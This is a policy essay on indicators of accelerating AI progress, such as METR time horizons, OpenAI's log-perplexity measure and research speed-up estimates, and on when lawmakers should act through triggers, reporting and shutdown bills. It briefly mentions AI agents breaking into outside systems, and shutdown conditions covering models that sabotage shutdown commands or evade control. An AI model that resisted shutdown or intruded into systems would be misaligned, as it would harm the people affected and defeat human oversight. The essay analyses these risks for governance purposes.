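The AI Futures Project moved its forecast by more than a year largely because of one new measurement. Lawmakers who would rather not depend on forecasts can watch such measurements themselves. An indicator is a measurable quantity that should differ between the rapid case, where dangerous capabilities develop faster than ordinary regulation can respond, and the slow case, where they don't. The law is already late for cyberattacks, so indicators matter less there than for harms that would require AI to work unsupervised for months. The time left before those harms depends on whether progress speeds up, holds its pace or slows down.

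### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator can separate rapid progress from slow progress only if the values expected in each case differ by much more than the measurement error. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. That is about 3.7 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace, so a single measurement this imprecise can't show whether progress over a year was rapid or slow.

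An indicator should also change before harm occurs. A count of AI-caused disasters would be accurate but would come too late. Waiting until AI fully automates research has a similar problem. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Measurement delays matter too. METR warns that it may measure a new model some time after its release, or skip it, because its staff can test only a limited number.

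Outsiders need to be able to check an indicator's reading. Naam, who doubts the short timelines, praises OpenAI for publishing its agents' success rates month by month and criticises Anthropic for hiding the best evidence of its speed-up. Sceptics and believers can't use such evidence to settle their disagreement unless they can see it.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. Companies now want high benchmark scores because high scores attract customers, but if a high score led to a legal restriction, the same companies would have a reason to score low. Todd prefers revenue because a company can train a model on a test more easily than it can persuade customers to pay for something useless. But no indicator meets every criterion. Revenue arrives after the capability that earns it, whereas a company can test a model internally months before anyone buys it.

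### Published scenarios and markers

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel how likely each of three scenarios is for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes good literature reviews and handles routine work, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the moderate scenario, AI is a skilled collaborator on substantial projects, but people still direct the research. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. In the institute's first survey, in 2025, the average expert gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, leaving about half for the moderate one.

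These scenarios work well in a survey, but they make poor indicators because each one combines many abilities. OpenAI's models have already produced groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, which fits poorly with the slow scenario. The rapid scenario is a poor fit too, because METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. The scenarios also describe 2030, so a legislature could check little against them in 2027.

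The AI Futures Project offers milestones that people can check along the way, in order from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. Its *AI 2027* scenario also gave multiples for how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress (better methods, as distinct from more computing power): 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and about 50 by September 2027.

If better methods account for half of all progress, tripling the pace at which methods improve doubles total progress. METR estimated roughly that doubling for Anthropic in October 2026, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. On the same assumption, methods improving at 1.5 times their old pace would raise total progress to 1.25 times the old rate. METR's range covers nearly all of the gap between 1.25 and 2, so the marker will clearly separate this scenario from slower ones only when methods improve at far more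 than 3 times their old pace.

Anthropic's early warning threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, is a more useful marker than most because the company has tied planned safeguards to it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by the time it reaches that point to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

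### OpenAI's pretraining measure

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of indicator. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The company tests each pretrained model on text held back from training and calculates

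log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. The middle column below assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice, and gives the geometric mean of p.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
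| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further capabilities, which nobody has identified |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a level they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

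The main advantage of perplexity is that a company can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before the later training that makes a model useful and long before release. It also applies to every generation of models, while benchmarks go out of date. OpenAI's chart shows a steep acceleration in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further one in the next internal model.

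OpenAI attributes this acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. METR, by contrast, estimates that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, and pretraining is only part of what METR measured. Still, OpenAI's account is a reason not to assume that every acceleration in 2026 comes from a feedback loop.

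Perplexity's worst weakness as a measure is that it doesn't count gains from training after the pretraining stage. By Lee's figures, METR's 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about six hours for GPT-5.2, a roughly 90-fold increase, while perplexity barely moved. That increase came largely from the later training. A limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of it, and companies facing such a limit would probably put more effort into the later stages.

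Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI reports results on a fixed snapshot of its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that no other laboratory has published figures. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. Researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

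Companies split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has to predict more text per token, so its score per token can be worse even if it predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change, which could have hidden some progress in 2024. The change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing, suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the amount of held-back text is small.

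The score has a floor because some text is inherently unpredictable, but nobody knows where that floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. A legislature that treated equal falls in the score as equal progress could therefore badly misjudge the later falls.

### The indicators side by side

In this table, S marks a threshold taken from a published source or calculated from published rates, and A marks one that is the author's judgement.

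| Indicator | Rapid case | Slow case | Latest reading | Who measures it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the ECI, released models | 28 points a year (A) | 14 points a year (S) | About 16, August 2025 to September 2026 | Epoch AI | Misses unreleased models |
| 80% time horizon | About 60 hours in June 2027 (S) | About 18 hours in June 2027 (S) | 4 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR | Few long tasks, and uncertain human times |
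| Unaided success on real four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 65% or more in May 2027 (A) | Under 50% in May 2027 (A) | 35% in October 2026 | OpenAI | Staff choose the tasks and an AI judges the results |
| Speed-up of AI research | Sustained at 2 times or more (S) | 1.3 times or less (A) | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) in October 2026 | METR, at Anthropic | One company, with the best evidence redacted |
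| Autonomous contributions: share of research that AI leads | Most of it by mid-2027 (S) | Under 40% in mid-2027 (A) | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude rates the work, and people still supervise it |
| Gap between internal and released models | 6 months or more in mid-2027 (A) | 3 months or less in mid-2027 (A) | Over 3 months in November 2026 | METR, at Anthropic | Safety delays widen it too |
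| Tasks without quick feedback | At least one in ten AI-designed evaluations useful in 2027 (A) | Still almost none useful (A) | None useful in November 2026 | METR | Small test that depends on human judgement |
| Developers' revenue | About 10-fold growth a year (S) | 3- to 4-fold growth a year (S) | 8-fold, annualised, early 2026 | Companies and the press | Follows prices and adoption as well as capability |
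| Training compute | Capability outruns compute (A) | Capability follows compute (A) | Faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's speed-up | METR; Epoch AI estimates compute for many models | Misses better methods |
| Log-perplexity | 0.70 by mid-2027 (value S, date A) | Above 0.70 at the end of 2027 (A) | About 0.76 in November 2026 | OpenAI | Covers only pretraining |

Both values for the 80% horizon are calculated from Mythos Preview's four hours, using a doubling time of 3.6 months for the rapid value and 6.4 months for the slow one. The rapid value for research tasks is an extrapolation of the present trend. Between March and October, the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 13% to 35%, which multiplied the odds of success by 3.6. If the odds grew by the same factor over another seven months, the rate would reach about 66%.

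A later measurement is much more informative when a threshold has been set in advance. Todd predicted six hours for Mythos Preview and called this a key thing to watch, because it would have meant half a year of progress in two months. The measured figure was four hours, two doublings above the one hour he gave for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. The result pointed to acceleration, though less than he had expected, and one pair of noisy estimates can't establish a trend.

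#### What counts as a speed-up

People use "speed-up" for several different quantities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses "serial labor acceleration", which is roughly how much faster staff would have to work to match the benefit they get from AI. It gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold rise in labour productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs other inputs, especially computing power. Anthropic's staff reported being 12 times as productive in October. A company could appear well short of a threshold of two or well past it, depending on which quantity it chose to report.

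Anyone who repeats METR's measurement in 2027 should compare the result with the same earlier period, which Infobae gives as March 2024 to October 2025. If the baseline includes the newer, faster pace, a company still advancing at double the old rate will appear to have stopped accelerating.

#### Autonomous work and hidden models

Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads comes close to measuring autonomy, but people still supervise the work. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Even if the index reached 50%, the more important half of the work could still depend on people.

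METR has an outside test, the "expenditure horizon", that doesn't require anyone to decide who deserves credit for an idea. The horizon is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. The Decoder gives horizons between $0 and $3,300 for the six models METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. If the horizon rose tenfold in a year, AI would be competitive on much more of the research. However, the estimate of human costs relies heavily on interviews with two contributors, and one small training problem may not resemble work on a frontier model.

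The gap between internal and released models is also an ambiguous indicator. The Indian Express reports that training of Anthropic's "Model 2" ended in July, yet the model was still unreleased when METR published its assessment in November. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's three newest internal models as better than any the public has seen. In the rapid case the gap should grow, because a company gains most by using its best model to develop the next one before selling access to it. But the gap also grows when a company holds a model back to make it safer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Measuring the gap in capability as well as in months would help, because three months of progress is 3.5 ECI points at the slow rate and 7 at the rapid one.

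#### Money and computing power

Todd calculates that revenue at the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep its rate once it has no more market share to take. This will soon be easier for outsiders to check, because Anthropic went public in November and listed companies must publish regular results.

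Training compute is a poor indicator by itself. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times as large as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, but it used less compute than GPT-4.5 because companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Somebody watching compute alone in 2025 would have concluded that progress was stalling, even though Epoch's index was rising steadily.

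Compute is a useful indicator only when paired with a measure of capability. If both grow faster, increased spending may explain the change. If only capability grows faster, better methods are probably responsible, and AI may be producing some of them. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capability growth had sped up while compute growth had not, but comparable figures for the other companies are missing.

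The rental price of chips is another promising indicator. Todd reasons that if AI workers become much more valuable, companies will bid up the price of the chips that run them. Prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by about 30% over four months in late 2025 and early 2026. Anyone can look up the price, and no single laboratory sets it. But a chip shortage would also raise it, even if AI had not become better at research.

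### A worked update

The rates of progress and the errors in this illustration are invented. Suppose the slow case predicts a rise of 14 ECI points a year and the rapid case predicts 28. After half a year, the predicted rises are 7 and 14 points. Suppose the index has risen by 14.

If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the reading favours the rapid case by a factor of

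e^([(x − s)² − (x − r)²] ÷ 2σ²)

where x is the observed gain, s the slow prediction and r the rapid one. Here the factor is e^(49 ÷ 2σ²). To update, multiply the earlier odds by it. The last column below starts from odds of 3 to 1 against the rapid case, which is a 25% chance.

| Observed gain | Error (σ) | Factor in favour of the rapid case | New chance of the rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points in half a year | 4 points | About 5 to 1 | 61% |
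| 14 points in half a year | 2 points | Over 400 to 1 | 99% |
| 7 points in a quarter | 4 points | About 1.5 to 1 | 33% |

The index rose at the same annual rate in every row, but one quarter of data is almost no help in distinguishing rapid progress from slow progress. Halving the measurement error in that quarter would give the same factor of about 5 as waiting another quarter. A government could therefore find out sooner by paying for better measurement.

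Factors in the hundreds are suspect because they are calculated as if only ordinary measurement error could mislead. If there were a 5% chance that the index would rise by 14 points in either case, perhaps because companies had tuned their models to its benchmarks, the factor of over 400 would fall to about 19.

The best public score rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The slow rate predicts a rise of about 15 points over that period, and the fast rate about 30. With an error of 4 points, the same formula favours the slow rate by nearly 200 to 1. This is strong evidence that public models did not advance at double speed throughout the period, but much weaker evidence against a recent acceleration inside the companies, which would have shown up in few of the models released by September.

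A single new release also won't show whether progress is rapid or slow. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. The newer model would score about 170 at the slow rate and about 173 at the rapid rate, a difference smaller than the assumed error.

### Why agreeing indicators can add little

Suppose five indicators each favour the rapid case by about 5 to 1. If their errors were independent, multiplying the factors would give odds of roughly 3,000 to 1, but if all five repeated the same measurement, the odds would still be about 5 to 1.

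Most real sets of indicators lie somewhere between. When n indicators have equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five indicators and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2, and the combined odds are about 7 to 1. A table with five rows in agreement can therefore contain little more evidence than a table with one.

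It is easy to miss when two indicators rest on the same data. Todd compared two readings of Claude Mythos Preview, one that put it on Epoch's trend and another, from Anthropic's index, that put it well ahead. A commenter pointed out that both used Anthropic's data and that the first had just been converted to Epoch's scale. METR's estimate of 1.9 and the Haiku system card's 1.7 also overlap, since the higher figure mainly adds newer models to the series.

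Indicators can also share a bias even when they use different data. Anthropic's index and METR's suite both rely heavily on tasks that a program can check, so training aimed at such tasks would raise scores on both and exaggerate the gain on messier work.

Indicators that would fail for different reasons are therefore a better choice. Revenue depends on what customers will pay, METR's judgement tasks depend on what experts find useful, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Two independent indicators with a factor of 5 each would give odds of 25 to 1, more than the five overlapping ones. Even revenue and perplexity aren't fully independent, because revenue pays for the computing power that lowers perplexity.

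### Where the present readings point

The measured speed-up at Anthropic and the fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity during 2026 both point to the rapid case. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored close to GPT-4's 0.91, and within a year OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around the spring of 2027. Revenue growth also points to the rapid case, though Todd's figures are from early 2026 and partly reflect the change in market shares. The rising success rate on OpenAI's longer research tasks leans towards the rapid case too, but models still fail a large share of those tasks.

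The slope of Epoch's public index points to slow progress, as do the results on tasks without quick feedback and the limited role of autonomous work in training new models. Naam's low estimates of the 80% horizon on real tasks also point to slow progress.

METR's 80% time horizon can't be used as an indicator until there is a value for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says relevant capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure". The gap between internal and released models is also hard to interpret while companies are delaying releases for safety. Training compute data rule out one explanation of Anthropic's speed-up but don't show whether the speed-up will last.

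The strongest evidence for rapid progress comes from inside the companies, while the strongest evidence for slow progress comes mostly from public models and outside tests. This could be because a recent acceleration has yet to reach the public, or because internal measures exaggerate progress by concentrating on what the companies train for. The two explanations predict different results for 2027. If the gains are real and general, Epoch's index should rise by about 14 points in six months once Anthropic's internal models, or equally strong successors, are released, and METR's staff should begin to find some AI-designed evaluations useful. If the index keeps rising by only about 7 points every six months after those releases, the internal figures were probably too high, or the acceleration was confined to Anthropic.

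## Weighing action too early against action too late

Indicators conflict on whether AI progress is speeding up, and another six months of data may not settle the matter. A government that has to decide before the evidence is clear could impose emergency measures when ordinary lawmaking would have been fast enough, or it could wait until irreversible harm has occurred.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Early action can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends neither course. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. That range is too wide for a legislature to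 work out how long it can wait.

### What each mistake costs

A rule written early may aim at the wrong target. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how this happened to the EU's AI Act. Its drafters began with particular uses of AI, then added duties for general-purpose models based on the computing power used to train them. Soon afterwards, companies found they could make models much better by letting them compute for longer before answering, and a threshold based on initial training does not count that computing. Leicht thinks California's SB 1047 would have had the same problem if it had become law.

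But SB 1047 is also evidence for acting early, because its main safeguards stayed relevant even though its method of choosing which models to cover became outdated. Two years after vetoing the bill, when AI agents had broken into outside systems, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to work out similar measures, including outside evaluators and a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

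Acting early can also shift power from Congress and the courts to the executive. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider "presidential regulation", such as the June order against Claude Fable 5, less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. But acting late can shift power in the same way. Congress had passed no law for a case like Fable 5, so the Commerce Department adapted one written for exports. LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded from the episode that the government needs a transparent and democratically legitimate way to deal with such risks.

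*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes another worry, that pressure for caution would mostly slow American developers, especially the careful ones, so that reckless developers would reach dangerous systems first. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. Freely downloadable models trail the frontier by four to six months. If they kept improving at their usual pace during a three-month halt in frontier development, they would close between half and three quarters of the gap. A two-week halt would close only about a tenth of it. Grace objects to treating a delay as worthless because it cannot last forever. It is also a mistake to treat every delay as giving up the lead to rivals.

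Late action is worst when the harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them, or an engineered virus after it has spread. A group of experts advising California Governor Gavin Newsom made this point in June 2025. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, they thought inaction could have an "extremely high" cost and the opportunity to set up effective governance might not last.

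### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares what an emergency measure would achieve with what it would cost. Act if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the rapid case, L is the loss if action comes too late, r is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's cost.

Only the ratio of L to C matters, so let L be 100. If the measure costs 1 and would prevent 20% of the loss, it breaks even when p is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 5%. If it would prevent only 2% of the loss, the break-even value rises to 50%. The table gives the break-even value of p for other costs.

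| Share of the loss prevented | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 1 | Cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 5% | 50% | Never worth it |

Published forecasts differ less than these values do. At the low end, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave its rapid scenario for 2030 an average probability of 23%. At the high end, the AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Neither event is exactly the rapid case, but suppose that reasonable estimates of p run from 20% to 60%. Everyone in that range should then support a measure that costs 1 and prevents 20% of the loss, and nobody should support one that costs 5 and prevents 2%. Their different estimates of p would lead them to disagree only about measures that break even at 25% or 50%.

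Much of the dispute is therefore about r and C. Amodei and Sanders are both alarmed by the pace of progress, but Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible (a low r) and might let authoritarian states get ahead (a high C). Thierer is also arguing for a low r when he doubts that officials could use a kill switch in time to stop a cyber intrusion. His fear that companies would do no more than a standard requires implies that r could be negative.

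Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. Its compromise is to work now on some risks and defer others until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them.

A measure can satisfy the rule without being the best choice. With p at 30%, a moratorium that costs 5 and prevents 20% of the loss has a net benefit of 1. A narrower measure that costs 1 and prevents 10% has a net benefit of 2. Supporters of Sanders's bill therefore need to show that it is better than both milder measures and no action.

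### How long to wait for better evidence

Waiting has some value, because later evidence may show that an expensive measure is unnecessary. Suppose a few months' wait would reveal for certain whether the rapid case is true, but the measure would by then prevent a smaller share of the loss, r₂ instead of r. As long as the measure would still be worth its cost, waiting is better than acting now if

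(1 − p) × C > p × L × (r − r₂)

The left side is the expected saving from not imposing a measure that turns out to be unnecessary. The right side is the expected extra harm from the delay.

If p is 20% and the share prevented falls from 20% to 15% during the wait, the right side is 1. For a measure that costs 5, the left side is 4, so the government should wait. For one that costs 1, the left side is 0.8, so it should act now. The evidence and the danger are the same in both cases, but the cheaper measure should come first because postponing it saves less.

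Real evidence is rarely so decisive. In the earlier worked example, a quarter's data on Epoch's index raised the chance of the rapid case only from 25% to 33%. If a measure is worth taking only when that chance is above 50%, the decision would stay the same and the quarter's wait would be wasted. Half a year's data raised the chance to 61%, which would change the decision.

A government can also pay for better evidence. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue for a standard, independently verified system for tracking the harm AI causes. Such records would help most with harms that build up gradually, such as fraud. They would be less useful for a first catastrophe, because there would be nothing to record until it happened.

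Lawmakers can wait only as long as the danger is further away than the time a response takes. At the fast rate, models reach a 50% time horizon of a working year in May 2028. If that horizon is dangerous, work on a law that takes 12 months has to start by May 2027, and work on one that takes 22 months should have started in July 2026. At the slow rate, the deadlines are September 2028 and November 2027. Lawmakers can postpone these deadlines by shortening the response time. Congress could do this by passing a law now whose strict provisions take effect only if a stated condition is met. It could then wait for evidence about the danger without having to start legislating when it arrives.

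### The precautionary argument and Thierer's reply

Sanders would rather be "safe than sorry," which is a short form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a possible serious harm justifies action before there is proof. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Thierer asks what would happen if officials told captains never to leave port or aspiring pilots never to leave the ground. He argues that progress and prosperity would suffer if a society applied the principle rigidly.

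American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, if any. Grace cites the ban to show that societies often hold back valuable technologies, so slowing AI would not be a radical idea. But the ban is also one of the best examples for Thierer, because it shows that a safety rule may do great harm for decades. Reason similarly blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States.

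Thierer's comparison with ships and aircraft is weaker. A shipwreck kills people on board, and shipbuilders learn from it. Trial and error works when society survives each error, and survival is less certain with an engineered pandemic. Aviation is also an awkward example for an opponent of prior approval, because regulators certify airliners before they carry passengers, and the industry has flourished anyway.

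One weakness of the precautionary principle is that a large enough L justifies almost anything. If L is a million instead of 100, a measure that costs 1 and prevents 2% of the loss breaks even when p is 0.005%, and hardly anyone could rule out a chance that small. But the calculation should also include the unlikely catastrophes that a halt could cause, because leaving them out decides the question in advance. A halt might let a dictatorship build powerful AI first, or delay a technology that would have prevented some other disaster.

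The case for precaution is strongest when the harm is irreversible, there is evidence of how it could happen, and the measure is cheap or easy to undo. Compulsory reporting of dangerous cyber capabilities fits that description well. Sanders's moratorium fits it badly because it would be expensive and has no fixed end, even if his fears are reasonable.

### The record of earlier alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. So a developer can overestimate the danger of a particular model. But no government took emergency action, and the precaution delayed one product by nine months. People did later misuse stronger models in the way OpenAI had predicted. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams,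 fraud and blackmail well documented, though nobody has systematic data on how common it is.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did, which shows that a voluntary pause can have almost no effect. Companies released many stronger models, and no AI catastrophe occurred in the following three years, so the world did not need the pause to avoid one in 2023. But the letter asked for time to develop shared safety rules that independent experts would audit, and did not predict a disaster within six months. In late 2026, American lawmakers were still arguing about who the auditors should be.

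In October 2024 Anthropic's *The Case for Targeted Regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months and warned that time to prevent risks in advance was running out fast. When that period ended in April 2026, California and the EU had laws on frontier models in force, but Congress had passed none. That month Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, and three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning was well timed for cyberattacks, but there is still no public evidence of comparable danger from biological weapons, which also worried Anthropic.

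The claim about a closing window is harder to assess, because Anthropic did not specify what would be impossible after the deadline. Governments could still legislate in May 2026, and in June Anthropic published new proposals for them. Such a warning can exaggerate how final the deadline is even when the danger is real.

Three alarms without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the next one will be false. If each had carried a 63% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none occurred. The three alarms also don't support the idea that false alarms have made the public stop listening. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Cato's concern about credibility, however, is specifically about politicians calling AI a national emergency, and there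 have been too few such declarations to show how people react when one proves wrong.

### Measures that take effect on a condition

A trigger is an indicator value, agreed in advance, at which a specified measure takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that such early warning systems could reduce the evidence dilemma. Some require a safeguard when new evidence of risk appears. Others reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

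#### Reporting and embedded evaluators

A trigger needs reliable data, so reporting has to start first. In November 2026 a panel advising Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, and it could use the disclosures to decide when to consider a cap.

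Companies already track their computing use, so disclosing it would take little extra work. But a company could double the computing power it gives to AI researchers without doubling its rate of progress, so a regulator would also need an estimate of the speed-up itself, such as METR's, made by the same method each time.

Evaluators embedded in a company can produce such estimates because they see unreleased models and can check what the company reports, but it is hard to keep them independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Anthropic has pitched a draft federal bill that would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to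 US lawmakers*. That would stop a company from buying a particular result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. California's panel suggests that state officials could assign the evaluators instead, which would address the problem more directly.

#### Shutdown powers

Several proposals would also let the government stop a model. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers development and internal use as well as release. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains a rival House bill, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the state's plan.

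| Proposal | Condition | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The same figures, if the risk is foreseeable and imminent and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
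| AI Kill Switch Act | Behaviour such as sabotaging a shutdown command, or unintended conduct that has caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security secretary |
| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials |

American proposals often set high thresholds for harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the bills it compared set theirs at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

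A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders. If the flaw in Fable 5 was minor, as Anthropic says, the government could not have suspended the model under the company's draft.

But a high threshold also excludes serious harms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not qualify. The draft, as reported, also specifies how large a harm must be but not how likely. A model with an even chance of killing 40 people, or 20 deaths on average, would fall below the threshold, while a model with a one in a thousand chance of killing 60, or 0.06 deaths on average, might exceed it. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because its definition of adequate safeguards weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks by the probability and magnitude of each, which is close to the decision rule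 above.

The word "imminent" narrows Anthropic's draft further. In June the company wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A model that could help a group build a biological weapon over the next year poses a significant risk, but a judge might not consider that risk imminent. Anthropic says the draft represents its June proposals. Charlie Bullock, of LawAI, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

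### How triggers fail

A trigger is too late if the danger arrives while officials are still measuring and arguing. To avoid that, they have to set it below the danger level by the growth they expect in the meantime:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(m ÷ d)

where m is the number of months between crossing the trigger and having the measure in force, and d is the doubling time. Suppose a time horizon of 2,000 hours is dangerous and the delay is six months. At the fast rate, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger has to be about 630 hours. At the slow rate it can be about 1,040 hours. A government that prepares for the fast rate and gets the slow one will impose its measure nearly five months before it needs to, which is the price of protection against being late.

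Triggers that require harm to have occurred come later still. CalMatters notes that California's SB 53 makes companies report an incident only if it involves deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so advocates want a lower threshold to cover cases like the summer's hackings. The AI Kill Switch Act is better because it would let officials act on a model's behaviour before anyone was hurt. But Anadolu Agency reports that the Act would cover only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, that might exclude experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

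Companies can also change a trigger as they approach it. They cannot be relied on to keep a promise that puts them at a disadvantage if they are free to rewrite it. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a serious reason, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But no safety test can measure a competitor's progress, and companies are most tempted to neglect safety when the race is close.

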